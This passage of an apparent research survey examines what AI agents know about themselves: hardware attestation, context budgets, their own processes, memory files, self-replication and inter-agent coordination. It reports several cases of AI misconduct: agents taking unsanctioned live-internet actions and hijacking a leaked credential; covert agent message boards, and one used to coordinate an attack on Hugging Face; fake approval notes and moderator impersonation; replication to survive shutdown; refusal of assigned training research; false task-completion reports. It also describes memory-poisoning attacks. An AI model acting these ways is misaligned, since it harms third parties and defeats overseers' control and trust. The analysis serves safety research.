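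AISI's main practical worry is that an agent could pass on what it has learned, because many of the institute's tests let agents use outside services. This access carries other risks too. In July 2026, agents in two of the institute's cybersecurity challenges took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances, according to an incident report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

### Weighing a claim about protected hardware

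An agent cannot detect some facts about the machine it runs on. For example, a trusted execution environment is an isolated region of a processor where even the operating system cannot read or change the running program. A language model computes the same thing inside such a region as on an ordinary server, so it cannot detect the difference.

Hardware makers offer a procedure called remote attestation to prove to outsiders what is running in the protected region. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and puts it in a report signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Any change to the code would change the fingerprint, so the outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The outsider can also supply a new random number for the report to include, which rules out a report reused from another session.

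*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a valid attestation report proves which code is running, but that the code may still be harmful. The guarantee also depends on the software that checks the report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on trust in the hardware vendor.

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) studied how agents weigh such a report against a mere claim in their prompt. Their setting is an old problem in economics, in which an inventor has to describe an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description may no longer need to pay. In a proposed arrangement called an NDAI zone, both sides send agents to negotiate inside protected hardware, and the program deletes the conversation if they reach no deal. The inventor's agent can then safely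 reveal everything, provided it really is in such a zone.

The study grew out of a failed experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances. Bottazzi and Park had expected language models to form more alliances if they could negotiate in an NDAI zone. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages. One possible reason was that they didn't act as if the zone's protection was real.

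In the new experiment, a model played the inventor's agent and answered a buyer's question about one of ten inventions. In one condition, the prompt said that the agent was not in protected hardware. In the other three, the prompt said that it was. In two of those three, the agent also had a tool for checking the attestation, which reported a pass in one condition and a failure in the other. Ten models each went through every combination of invention and condition five times, for 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

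| Model | Told it is unprotected | Told it is protected | Told it is protected, check passes | Told it is protected, check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

An unsupported one-sentence claim in the prompt made the models reveal more on average. A failed check made all ten reveal less than the claim alone did. A passed check had little effect on average because large changes canceled out. Seven models revealed more and three revealed less, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose scores each fell by about 71%.

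Bottazzi and Park summarize each model's response in an index. For a passed check, the index is the change in disclosure due to the check, divided by the sum of the absolute changes due to the claim and the check. A score of 1 means that only the check mattered, 0 means that only the claim did, and a negative score means that passing the check reduced disclosure. Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.403 / (0.053 + 0.403) = 0.88, and Opus 4.6 scores 0.039 / (0.026 + 0.039) = 0.60. The index doesn't measure how much a model reacted. The check changed Sonnet's disclosure about ten times as much as it changed Opus's.

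They conclude that current models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety. Good reasoning would produce some of this asymmetry. If a model already thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true, a passed check can add at most 10 percentage points, while a failed one can remove up to 90. That doesn't explain why three models became more guarded after a passed check. Perhaps being offered a security check made them think about security. A condition in which the agent had the tool but did not use it could have tested this.

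It is also unclear how a model should respond to a passed check. In ordinary attestation, the outsider can trust the checking software because they run it themselves. Here the agent only reads a line of text from a tool that someone else operates, and whoever controls the scaffold could fake a "pass" as easily as a claim in the prompt. In the experiment, the attestation results were simulated and none of the models ran in protected hardware, so Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure in response to a false report.

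Bottazzi and Park had good reason to simulate the hardware, since nobody outside a real NDAI zone could read the agent's answers to score them. But they measured only what the models revealed, which is an indirect sign of what the models believed. Opus 4.6, for example, revealed little in every condition, which could mean that it doubted the evidence or just that it is a cautious negotiator.

### Misjudging how full the context window is

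An agent's context window has limited space, and tool results fill it during a long task. The agent then has to decide what to keep and what to move into storage, so it needs to know how much space each item takes.

In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether models know this. They took 29 transcripts of agents working on long office-type tasks, each cut off just before the agent first moved something into storage. They removed every mention of token counts and limited each transcript to 100,000 tokens. Four models then estimated the size of the whole transcript and of single messages, and judged which of two messages was longer when one was at most twice the length of the other.

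Size estimates are scored by relative error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true size, divided by the true size. The table gives the median.

| Model | Error for whole transcript | Error for single messages | Correct on which is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.44 | 0.28 | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.24 | 68% |

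For a transcript of 80,000 tokens, an error of 0.43 is about 34,000 tokens, and an error of 0.84 is about 67,000. The estimates were also nearly unrelated to the true sizes. But the models did better on the comparisons than guessing, which would get only 50% right.

When the researchers added a list of token counts to the prompt, the median error for the whole transcript fell to zero in all four models, since they only had to copy a number. But when comparing messages, Sonnet 4.5 still picked the longer one only 83% of the time, even with the list.

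An OpenClaw agent could work out an employee's name from a network setting, yet these four models couldn't tell whether their own transcript was half as long as they thought. The tests differ because the OpenClaw agent could look things up, while the four models had to judge by reading alone. They would have answered correctly with a program that counts tokens. Agents seem good at finding facts that are recorded somewhere as text and poor at sensing other facts.

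The missing information affects what agents do. Xu and colleagues built a system that shows the agent a live table of each item's size and age and of the space remaining, and lets it store items and retrieve them unchanged. On 75 long tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 with the full system and 28 with the same storage tools but no table. It stored items 69 times and retrieved them 105 times with the table, compared with 255 stores and 57 retrievals without it. The table also raised scores on two other benchmarks, by 8 and 5 percentage points. Most of these results rest on one attempt per task, so the exact differences are uncertain.

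Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cost of not knowing sizes, in a simplified case. The context holds n items. One is bulky and no longer needed, and the agent will need all the others again. The bulky item is κ times as large as each of the others, and the agent has to free as much space as it occupies. Let I be the number of bits of information the agent has about which item is the bulky one. The average number of needed items it puts away, E[Z], then satisfies

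E[Z] ≥ κ · (1 − (I + 1) / ν), where ν = log₂((n − κ) / κ)

With 1,028 items and κ = 4, ν = log₂ 256 = 8. An agent with no information puts away on average at least 4 · (1 − 1/8) = 3.5 needed items out of a possible 4. With 3 bits of information, this lower bound falls to 2. A complete list of sizes supplies about 10 bits, enough to identify the bulky item, so the agent puts away nothing it needs.

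Practice may somewhat improve a model's sense of size. After the researchers trained a small Qwen model to manage its context, it judged the state of that context better even without the table, although the training never rewarded accurate judgments.

### Knowing what it has used but not what it will need

A live count shows an agent how much it has used, but to plan its work the agent also has to estimate how much more it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, fixing software bugs and managing a warehouse. Each model first did the task without a limit. The researchers then replayed the record up to each step, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need. The model could also answer that the task had become impossible. The resource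 was tokens in the first three tasks, and money, time and storage space in the warehouse.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they would need more often than they overestimated it. The true amount fell within the predicted range at most half of the time, and usually much less often. In runs that eventually failed, the models called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly warned of failure only in the last fifth.

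Being good at a task did not make a model much better at predicting the resources the task would use. On web research, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 76%, but only 23% of its predicted ranges contained the true amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded less often, but 37% of its ranges contained the true amount. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple formula that assumes spending will continue at the same average rate. The models mostly predicted storage space better than the formula did, but the formula was often about as accurate as the models at predicting money.

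Although the warnings came late, stopping a run when the model labeled it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and reduced the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Forecasting future use depends only partly on self-knowledge. It also depends on how hard the rest of the task turns out to be, which an agent can't learn from even a perfect count of its past use.

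### Training a model to report its own routing

A scaffold can count tokens for the agent, but a model also has internal states that no ordinary scaffold displays. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report some of them. In people, proprioception is the sense of where one's body parts are. Geiping distinguishes it from introspection because an observer can see whether a person is right about where their arm is, but can't check a report about a thought in the same way.

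For a language model, a trained ability to report a state counts as proprioception if it meets three criteria:

1. The state exists whether or not the model reports it, the report does not change it, and an observer with access to all the model's computations can check it.
2. The state is internal, so nobody can read it directly from the text the model writes, though it may be possible to infer it with enough computation.
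3. When the state changes naturally, the report changes too, even if the visible text stays the same.

The size of a context window fails the second criterion, since anyone with the text can count its tokens. Geiping's main example, which meets the criterion, involves mixture-of-experts models. In these models, which include many recent ones, a layer contains many small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. One could ask which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts, so a random guess has a 0.4% chance of being right.

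Ordinary training never shows a model its own routing, so Geiping expects untrained models to be unable to report it. The right answers change as training changes the weights, so a model trained on stored answers would learn about an earlier version of itself. Geiping therefore read each answer from the same computation that the training step used. The training also gave little weight to questions that a lookup table could answer with the most common expert for that word and layer.

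The most detailed results are for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a smaller model with 32 experts per layer. The rows below compare its answers with random guessing and the lookup table. In each row, the model had trained on four related types of question and gave its answers in normal conversation.

| Question about a given word | Guessing | Lookup table | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
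| Which expert came in a lower place, such as third? | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| What share of the weight did the top expert get? | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| What was the likeliest next token that did not follow? | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction (entropy)? | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| At which layer did the prediction settle? | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

A version trained only on the first question reached 70.5%, and it was right 62.5% of the time even where the lookup table was wrong. So it had learned much more than which expert usually handles which word. It had hardly learned to report the share of the weight or the layer at which a prediction settles. Models with up to 256 experts per layer also learned to report their routing, though less reliably. Their performance on words from their own earlier replies varied greatly between model families.

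These scores don't show that the model reads its router's choice directly. That choice follows almost entirely from the text and the weights, so the model might learn to predict from the text which expert the router would choose. Another model might learn to do the same, given the same text and enough examples. By design, Geiping's criteria don't specify how the information reaches the report.

The third criterion comes closer to settling this, and Geiping found a natural way to test it. A computer rounds numbers slightly differently when it processes several requests together than when it processes one alone. If two experts are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, even though the text is the same. In such cases the trained model named one of the two tied experts, but it could only guess which had scored higher. It therefore failed when it could not infer the answer from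 the text. The test is very demanding, since the two scores differ only by a rounding error.

In a second test, Geiping changed the routing artificially, which never happened in training. Models that had completed both stages of training still named the chosen expert more often than chance, except when a completely random expert had replaced the top one. The models may have had real access to the changed state, or they may have learned only which few experts are plausible for a word. In the second case, they would also do well when the replacement was plausible and fail when it was random.

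Learning to report these states did not make the model more aware of its situation overall. LFM2.5 scored 42.4% on the Situational Awareness Dataset before training and between 40.7% and 41.5% after, depending on the questions it had trained on. On that benchmark, the model trained on routing did slightly better on introspection and possibly on noticing when it was being evaluated. It was also less likely to claim human attributes, such as being able to scratch its head. On a separate test of whether a model notices that someone has interfered with its work, balanced accuracy was 50% before training and stayed within three percentage points of that.

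The training also did little to improve detection of injected concepts, the task on which Claude Opus 4.1 had some success. The model trained on questions about its next-token predictions went from reporting none of the injections to reporting 21% of them. But it also reported an injection in 35% of the trials without one, so it had only become more willing to say yes.

Geiping mentions the simpler alternative of giving an agent a tool that looks up its model's internal values. The answers would be exact, like the token counts in the live table. But the agent would learn about its own state from text that someone else supplies, and it could check that text no better than it could check the attestation.

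## Handling its own processes, settings, memory and weights

During ordinary work, an agent comes across its own processes and files while fixing a bug or cleaning up after a crash, not because anyone asked it to investigate its host. It may change or delete them without noticing that they are its own.

### Ending its own process

The most obvious mistake an agent can make is to kill the program it is running in. Coding agents routinely stop programs. GitHub's introduction to its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, includes killing the process on port 3000 (a numbered network address on the machine) as an example request. Users have reported that more than one coding agent chose its targets too broadly and stopped its own program too.

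Suppose an agent has to stop a web application before rebuilding it. The application runs on Node and .NET, two common platforms, so its processes appear as "node" and "dotnet". The agent lists the processes that started in the last three hours. It sees the first three columns below but not the last.

| Process number | Name | Started | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4100 | node | 9:02 | the agent's own program |
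| 4216 | powershell | 9:03 | the shell that runs the agent's commands |
| 4388 | dotnet | 9:40 | the web application |
| 4402 | node | 9:40 | the application's web pages |
| 5170 | node | 10:05 | a helper for the user's editor |

The agent kills every recent "node" and "dotnet" process, including 4100. It may have learned that many coding agents run on Node, and it can see that 4100 is a Node process. But it has not identified 4100 as the process running it, and nothing in the list indicates this.

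The agent could have identified the process its session depends on by checking its shell's parent processes. The operating system records which process started each process, and a shell can report its own number, here 4216. The parent of 4216 is 4100, so killing 4100 would probably end the session. The agent would be inferring this from clues, as anyone with access to the same shell could. The check would miss helper programs that 4100 started to provide tools, because they are not ancestors of the shell. It also would not prevent the agent from killing the user's editor.

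An agent can avoid killing its own process without knowing which process that is. It can look up which process is using the application's port and kill only that one. An agent that never kills itself may just be choosing its targets carefully, much as an agent could keep anvils off its hardware without representing the hardware as itself.

Agents also have little chance to learn from the mistake. If the agent's program dies, the agent takes no further steps, so it can't notice what it did. If only the shell dies, the agent may see only a message that a tool was interrupted, assume it was a glitch and run the same command again.

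Developers can make the clues easier to read. According to the release notes that ClaudeLog reproduces, version 1.0.17 of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, changed its name in the process list from "node" to "claude". A Claude model is more likely to connect that name with itself. But if a user has two sessions open, both processes are called "claude", and the agent still needs the parent check to find out which one it is in.

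OpenAI described a more drastic attempt on July 20, 2026. An internal model had many stuck file searches and every shell command was hanging, so it ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out and killed nothing, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity. The developer Schmalbach explains in *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* that Linux exempts only the machine's first process and the process that sends the signal from this command. The sender here would have been the shell or a program it started. Whether the command could have killed the agent's own program depends on where that program ran and under which account.

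These reports are all anecdotes, and nobody knows how often agents make this mistake. Schmalbach notes that OpenAI gives no frequency either. The reports also don't show whether the agents couldn't identify their own process or just didn't think to. An experimenter could test this by asking some agents, before they act, which process in the list is theirs. If most answer correctly, but agents that weren't asked still kill their own process, then agents can usually identify it but don't think to.

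### Files that shape what it does next

A user notices a dead session within minutes, but a bad entry in an agent's memory can go unnoticed for weeks. The scaffold loads that memory into later sessions, along with saved instructions and settings. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, call such resources self-state. Their definition goes by function, not filename: a file belongs to the agent's self-state if changing it can influence the agent's later decisions, its use of tools or what it remembers. They divide self-state into three classes:

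- **Instructions** set the agent's persona, its assumptions about the user, its rules of behavior, and how and when it should use its tools. Skills, which are saved instructions for a kind of task, fit here.
- **Memory** holds lasting general notes, records of single sessions, and notes on particular topics.
- **Configuration** holds the settings the agent runs with and its schedule of recurring actions.

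The agent needs write access to some of these files, since it can't remember anything without writing to its memory. Developers have been widening this access. In May 2026, Anthropic let scheduled tasks change their own schedule or prompt while they run. Anthropic says that since November 9, 2026, "mods", extensions that Claude writes for Claude Code, turn on without the user's approval in some modes.

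Other files get more protection. Claude's file tools prompt for approval before editing the user's settings files and, since October 30, the local copy of an organization's settings. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205* list a new rule that blocks tampering with session transcripts in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces many of the user's approvals. These rules apply whether or not the agent knows what the files are, so an agent leaving its settings and transcripts alone is little evidence of whether it recognizes them.

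An agent that can write to its own memory can carry mistakes into later sessions. Suppose it wrongly concludes that a project's tests are broken and saves a note to ignore them. In the next session, it sees the note without the evidence behind it and has little reason to doubt it. An attacker can also exploit this by placing text where the agent will read it and getting the agent to save a false entry.

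Recognizing the entry as its own wouldn't help the agent, because the agent did write it. Claude models notice inserted messages mainly because the style differs from their own, and an entry the agent had put into its own words would presumably lack that clue. The agent would have to know where the idea came from.

### What the operating system can and can't do

Chen and colleagues define a self-state attack as a change to these files that an attacker gets the agent to make with its own legitimate permissions. They classify attacks by target (instructions, memory or configuration), mechanism (changing content, adding it, deleting it or making a file unreadable), size (from a whole file down to a few bytes) and timing (all at once, during busy or quiet periods, or spread over a long time).

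The difficulty for the operating system is that it may see the same thing in an attack and in ordinary work. Let a be a change the attacker induced and ℓ a legitimate one, and let π(x) stand for everything a defense learns about a change x: which account made it, to which file, by what kind of operation, and details such as the change in file size. If

π(a) = π(ℓ)

then a defense that relies only on this information has to allow both changes or block both. Chen and colleagues don't say that every attack overlaps with a legitimate change in this way, or that no defense could look at more.

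One paper tested several protections for an agent's main memory file against six ways of changing it. The test used a small agent modeled on OpenClaw, which was given coding, research, operations and general office work. Making the file read-only blocked three of the six methods, or four if the administrator's account owned the file. Three stricter mechanisms blocked all six, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

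Detection involved the same trade-off. The table shows four of the nine detectors, tested on 55 runs with an attack and 60 ordinary runs. In 32 of the ordinary runs, the agent changed its own files for legitimate reasons.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | files that differ before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
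| STIDE | unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| CART | unusual writes, using a trained decision tree | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE's balanced accuracy, with "attack" as the "yes" answer, is (95% + 47%) / 2 = 71%, but this doesn't show that AIDE can tell attacks from legitimate changes. AIDE flagged all 32 ordinary runs in which the agent had changed its own files, and no other ordinary runs. It therefore detects only that self-state changed. CART raised few false alarms, but it could judge only 23 of the 55 attacks.

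The operating system is much better at establishing who made a change. In 21 attacks and 21 matched clean runs, its records always identified the changed file and traced the change to the agent. This doesn't help distinguish an attack from a clean run, though, because the result is the same in both.

Backups worked well as long as the agent couldn't reach them. Chen and colleagues restored the files after all eight attacks they tried, but when the backups belonged to the agent's own account, an attack could destroy them too. Someone also has to choose which version to restore, because a recent one may already contain the planted entry and an older one lacks whatever the agent has legitimately learned since.

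Chen and colleagues suggest making changes to an agent's self-state a separate step, for example by having a trusted program decide which to accept. That program could take into account the agent's current task and the file's purpose. The researchers haven't tested whether this would be enough.

### Keeping its own service running

Many agents, like the one in AISI's sandbox, have no access to their own weights. When such an agent copies "itself", it copies only its program and settings, and the copy calls the same remote model. An agent built on an open-weight model can sometimes copy the weights too.

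According to *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), earlier studies of self-replication mainly tested whether agents could copy themselves when instructed to. If the instruction also lists the files to copy, such a test measures technical skill, and the agent doesn't need to recognize the files as its own. Zhang and colleagues instead gave agents a job in which making copies was one way to succeed.

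Their agents ran on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. In Kubernetes, a deployment is a set of identical running copies of a program, called replicas, and an operator can change their number with one command. There were two scenarios, with ten trials for each of 21 models:

- **Load:** requests pile up and the service becomes slow. The agent has to bring it back to a healthy state, for which three replicas are enough.
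- **Shutdown:** an outside process keeps reducing the number of replicas in the agent's deployment. The agent has to keep its service available, and it succeeds only if it creates a new, separate deployment.

For six of the models, the table gives the number of trials, out of ten, in which the model made at least one copy, made more copies than the task required, or created the new deployment.

| Model | Load: copied | Load: too many | Shutdown: copied | Shutdown: new deployment | Shutdown: too many |
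|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues combine these results into a risk score:

risk = SR × (0.5 · OR + 0.5 · A)

SR is the share of trials with at least one copy, OR is the share with too many copies, and A is the total number of copies, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two copies in each load trial, so A was about 0.1 and the model's score was 1 × (0 + 0.05) = 0.05. In the shutdown scenario, it scored 1 × (0.45 + 0.5) = 0.95.

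I read this jump as agents overdoing their assignment rather than trying to survive. The prompt in the shutdown scenario gave them the "primary mission" of keeping their service continuously available, and the test counted escaping the shrinking deployment as success. Making too many copies can still be dangerous, but the danger doesn't depend on whether the service is the agent's own.

The risk score's count of excess copies also evidently leaves out repairs to an existing deployment. In one published shutdown run, Qwen-2.5-72b set its deployment to nine replicas, saw the number fall, waited a minute and set it to nine again, but never tried a new deployment. Its risk score for this scenario is zero. Other models also kept repairing a deployment that was bound to disappear.

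### What these agents knew about themselves

The prompts told every agent that it was a service on the cluster, and the shutdown prompt also mentioned "your Deployment", but none of them named the deployment. The published command logs show how some agents identified theirs. One successful agent looked up its machine's hostname, which contained the name of its replica. It then checked what that replica belonged to, and from there found its deployment, "replica-1". It had already read an operations manual, which may have explained these steps.

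Qwen3-8b skipped them in one load trial. It picked the first deployment in the list, a decoy, and scaled it to five replicas and then to ten, while its own service stayed overloaded. The reported measures don't show how often each model picked the right deployment, which would be the most informative measure of recognition.

In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right deployment but still made a mistake afterward. It created a healthy new deployment, checked the old one, saw that it was still shrinking, and created a second new one. Zhang and colleagues think it didn't realize the task was complete. It may have kept treating the old deployment as its own service after the service had moved, but we can't tell from the log alone.

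They also report that threatening the agent makes it more willing to break rules, but the difference they found, one trial in ten, is too small to support this. In a variant of the load scenario, the prompt forbade using cluster resources, and o4-mini made copies in two of ten trials, down from nine without the ban. When the prompt added that failure would get the agent shut down and replaced, it made copies in three. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying when it was banned, but the published figures show this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials each time.

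A control would help more than a larger sample. Researchers could rerun the shutdown scenario with another agent's deployment and give the same order to keep it available. If agents made just as many copies, the behavior would not depend on the deployment being their own.

### Refusing to work on its own training

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had to improve, change or monitor another model. In some scenarios, that model had the same name as the research assistant. In others, it was called "the experimental candidate model". The aims of the research also varied, from better math performance to less self-preservation or less inappropriate whistleblowing.

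The researchers looked for sabotage and found none. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Sometimes they objected that they shouldn't take part in training themselves and that such work needed human approval and oversight. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar refusals.

The comparison gives reason to doubt that this objection caused the refusals. When the subject was a different model, the overall refusal rate stayed about the same for both safety research and general research. The aim of the research mattered much more. For example, the models told Souly and colleagues that self-preservation is sometimes valid and worth keeping. So a model may cite its own involvement when it can and refuse on other grounds when it can't. The comparison is imperfect, since a model could also see an "experimental candidate"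 as its replacement. The shared name did generally make the Opus 4.5 version more suspicious of the scenario.

Some refusals were easy to miss. In the runs without a user, both Claude models often called the tool for reporting that a task was complete without having attempted the task. They sometimes did the task after a few automatic reminders.

Refusals also occurred outside the simulations. A researcher at AISI asked Claude Code to alter transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused, citing the integrity of evaluations, until the researcher added a project instruction file explaining why the research was important. Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. This addition was legitimate, but the same kind of influence over a model makes instruction files attractive to attackers.

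In the simulations, the models knew that they were the subject because the researchers had given each model and its subject the same name. Matching two names takes little recognition, so the refusals mainly show how the models acted once they knew. To test recognition, researchers could leave out the name, supply only evidence such as the subject's transcripts or configuration files, and see whether a model still objects to training itself.

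## Finding what copies of itself have left behind

Evaluators often run the same task many times, each time with a new instance of the model in its own sandbox, and treat the runs as independent trials. But if the agents can all write to the same website, server or account, one agent may find something that a copy left there. It may not know that a copy wrote it, but may still be able to use it.

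### A shared account in a cyber test

This happened in July 2026, in a test that AISI ran on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. To find the limit of what the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that providers use to block misuse.

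From July 25 to 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other things it had made, and later agents found and used them. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of the incident by the company Chaos Labs, reports that a Mythos 5 agent had put a login credential in a public post, and that agents in separate runs found it, took control of the account and used a shared code repository as a message board. In another run, GPT-5.6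 Sol also found the credential and used the account.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so none of this required breaking out of a sandbox. It may not have required much luck either, because agents with the same task tend to look for the same things. An agent that searches GitHub for names from the challenge may find what another agent left after the same search.

In its summary of the incident, AISI does not say whether the later agents thought the author was a copy of themselves, another model or a person. The messages offered help to agents on the same challenge, so a reader could infer, without recognizing the style, that one of those agents had written them, but not which model it was. An agent could also have thought that the test's designers had planted the account as a clue. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports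 that in replications of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated.

Using the account is weak evidence of recognition, because a working login is useful no matter who created it. Sol, a different company's model, also used it. Researchers could test for recognition by planting the same account and note in a simulated network, varying whether they are attributed to a copy of the agent, another model or a person, and comparing how much agents use them.

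An agent would also be unwise to trust a note just because it seems to come from another agent. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a fake bot message. A Mythos 5 agent left the message for the next AI agent, falsely claiming that a code change had been approved.

### Finding partners by task

Another incident that month provides better evidence of who agents thought the other agents were, because outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how that isolation failed.

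Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. While looking for a way to cheat, they explored an internal server that supplied their software packages, and noticed file paths that other users had fetched. One agent then set up a message board in the server's cache. Roughly 1,200 agents took part within five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

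One agent that discovered the board wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" It was right that agents, not people, had been writing there. Most of them were copies of one another, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the agents seem to have sorted themselves by task. The founder of the board named itself after its task, and "exact duplicates" meant agents with the same task. Some of these duplicates formed teams. When a second agent with the founder's task arrived about ten hours later, the founder gave it a dossier of its own research. Choosing partners by task is a sensible way to get help, because an agent with the same task has more useful information than a copy working on something else.

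Some agents got information for the others by running experiments that could make them fail their own task. An agent might do this if it regarded a copy's success as its own, but it might also be cooperative. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. They also relied on AI to analyze most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, so they could have missed remarks about copies.

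The name on a message board post is only a clue to who wrote it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made on a small German wiki. The same agents impersonated the site's moderators.

### Telling which model is on the other side

If a message carries no reliable name, an agent has to infer the author from the text. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term "interlocutor awareness" for the ability to infer a conversation partner's identity and characteristics. They tested nine models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families, all from early 2025 or before.

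One model answered a question, and another read the answer and picked the author's model family from a list. The questions covered math, code, summaries, general conversation, elections and moral dilemmas, with 100 examples from each of six datasets. Most of the tests used a single reply, so they are closer to the tests of finished texts than to a real conversation.

Models did best on their own family. Many identified more than 90% of its answers correctly, which Choi and colleagues describe as reliable recognition. Their other measure, the F1 score, gives a less favorable picture. If R is the share of the family's texts that the model finds and P is the share of its "my family" answers that are right, then

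F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose each family wrote a fifth of the texts, and a model always names its own family. It identifies all of that family's texts, so its recall (R) is 1, but only a fifth of its answers are right, so its precision (P) is 0.2. Its F1 score is 2 · 0.2 · 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33. On the math problems, the GPT models scored only slightly higher for their own family, at 0.37. A high success rate on the family's own texts may therefore reflect a habit of naming that family. In the test by Bai and colleagues, about half of the ten models never named themselves, so this habit evidently depends on the model or the test.

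Models were poor at identifying text from other families, though somewhat better with GPT. Their accuracy was 33.8% when the model that wrote the text had probably been released early enough to appear in their training data, and 14.9% when it had not. Random guessing among five families would get 20%. A new model may therefore have trouble using what it learned in training to recognize text by its copies, because little or none of their output existed when it was trained.

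Experiments by Desai and colleagues showed that newer models are much better at identifying texts written by the largest developers' models. But those texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and an agent would probably find it harder to identify a few lines of code or a list of file names.

### What changes when a model knows the name

Choi and colleagues also told models whom they were dealing with and observed how their behavior changed. In one experiment, a model explained math problems to another model, which then solved them. The explainer knew either the solver's name or only that it was "another agent". On 100 problems, revealing the name improved the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10% and hardly affected strong ones. The gains were also more noticeable when models explained problems to themselves or to a model from the same family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations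 were about equally helpful whether or not it knew the solver's name.

In a second experiment, a model answered each question twice, once after being told which model would judge the answers and once without being told. The judge then chose between the two answers. In most pairings, it chose the one written for it. But when DeepSeek was told that it would be its own judge, the answers it wrote won 0.63 times as often as those it wrote without being told.

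In the third experiment, models were asked to rephrase harmful requests so that another model would comply. Knowing the other model's name made no significant difference to how often this worked.

Because the researchers supplied the names, these results show how models use an identity they are given, but not whether they could have discovered it. They also don't show that models treat copies specially, since an explainer may help its copy more just because it knows better what that copy finds difficult.

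### Copying without recognizing the author

An agent can also pick up a behavior from a trace without identifying who left it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among coding agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments, most of them with the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, and fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance.

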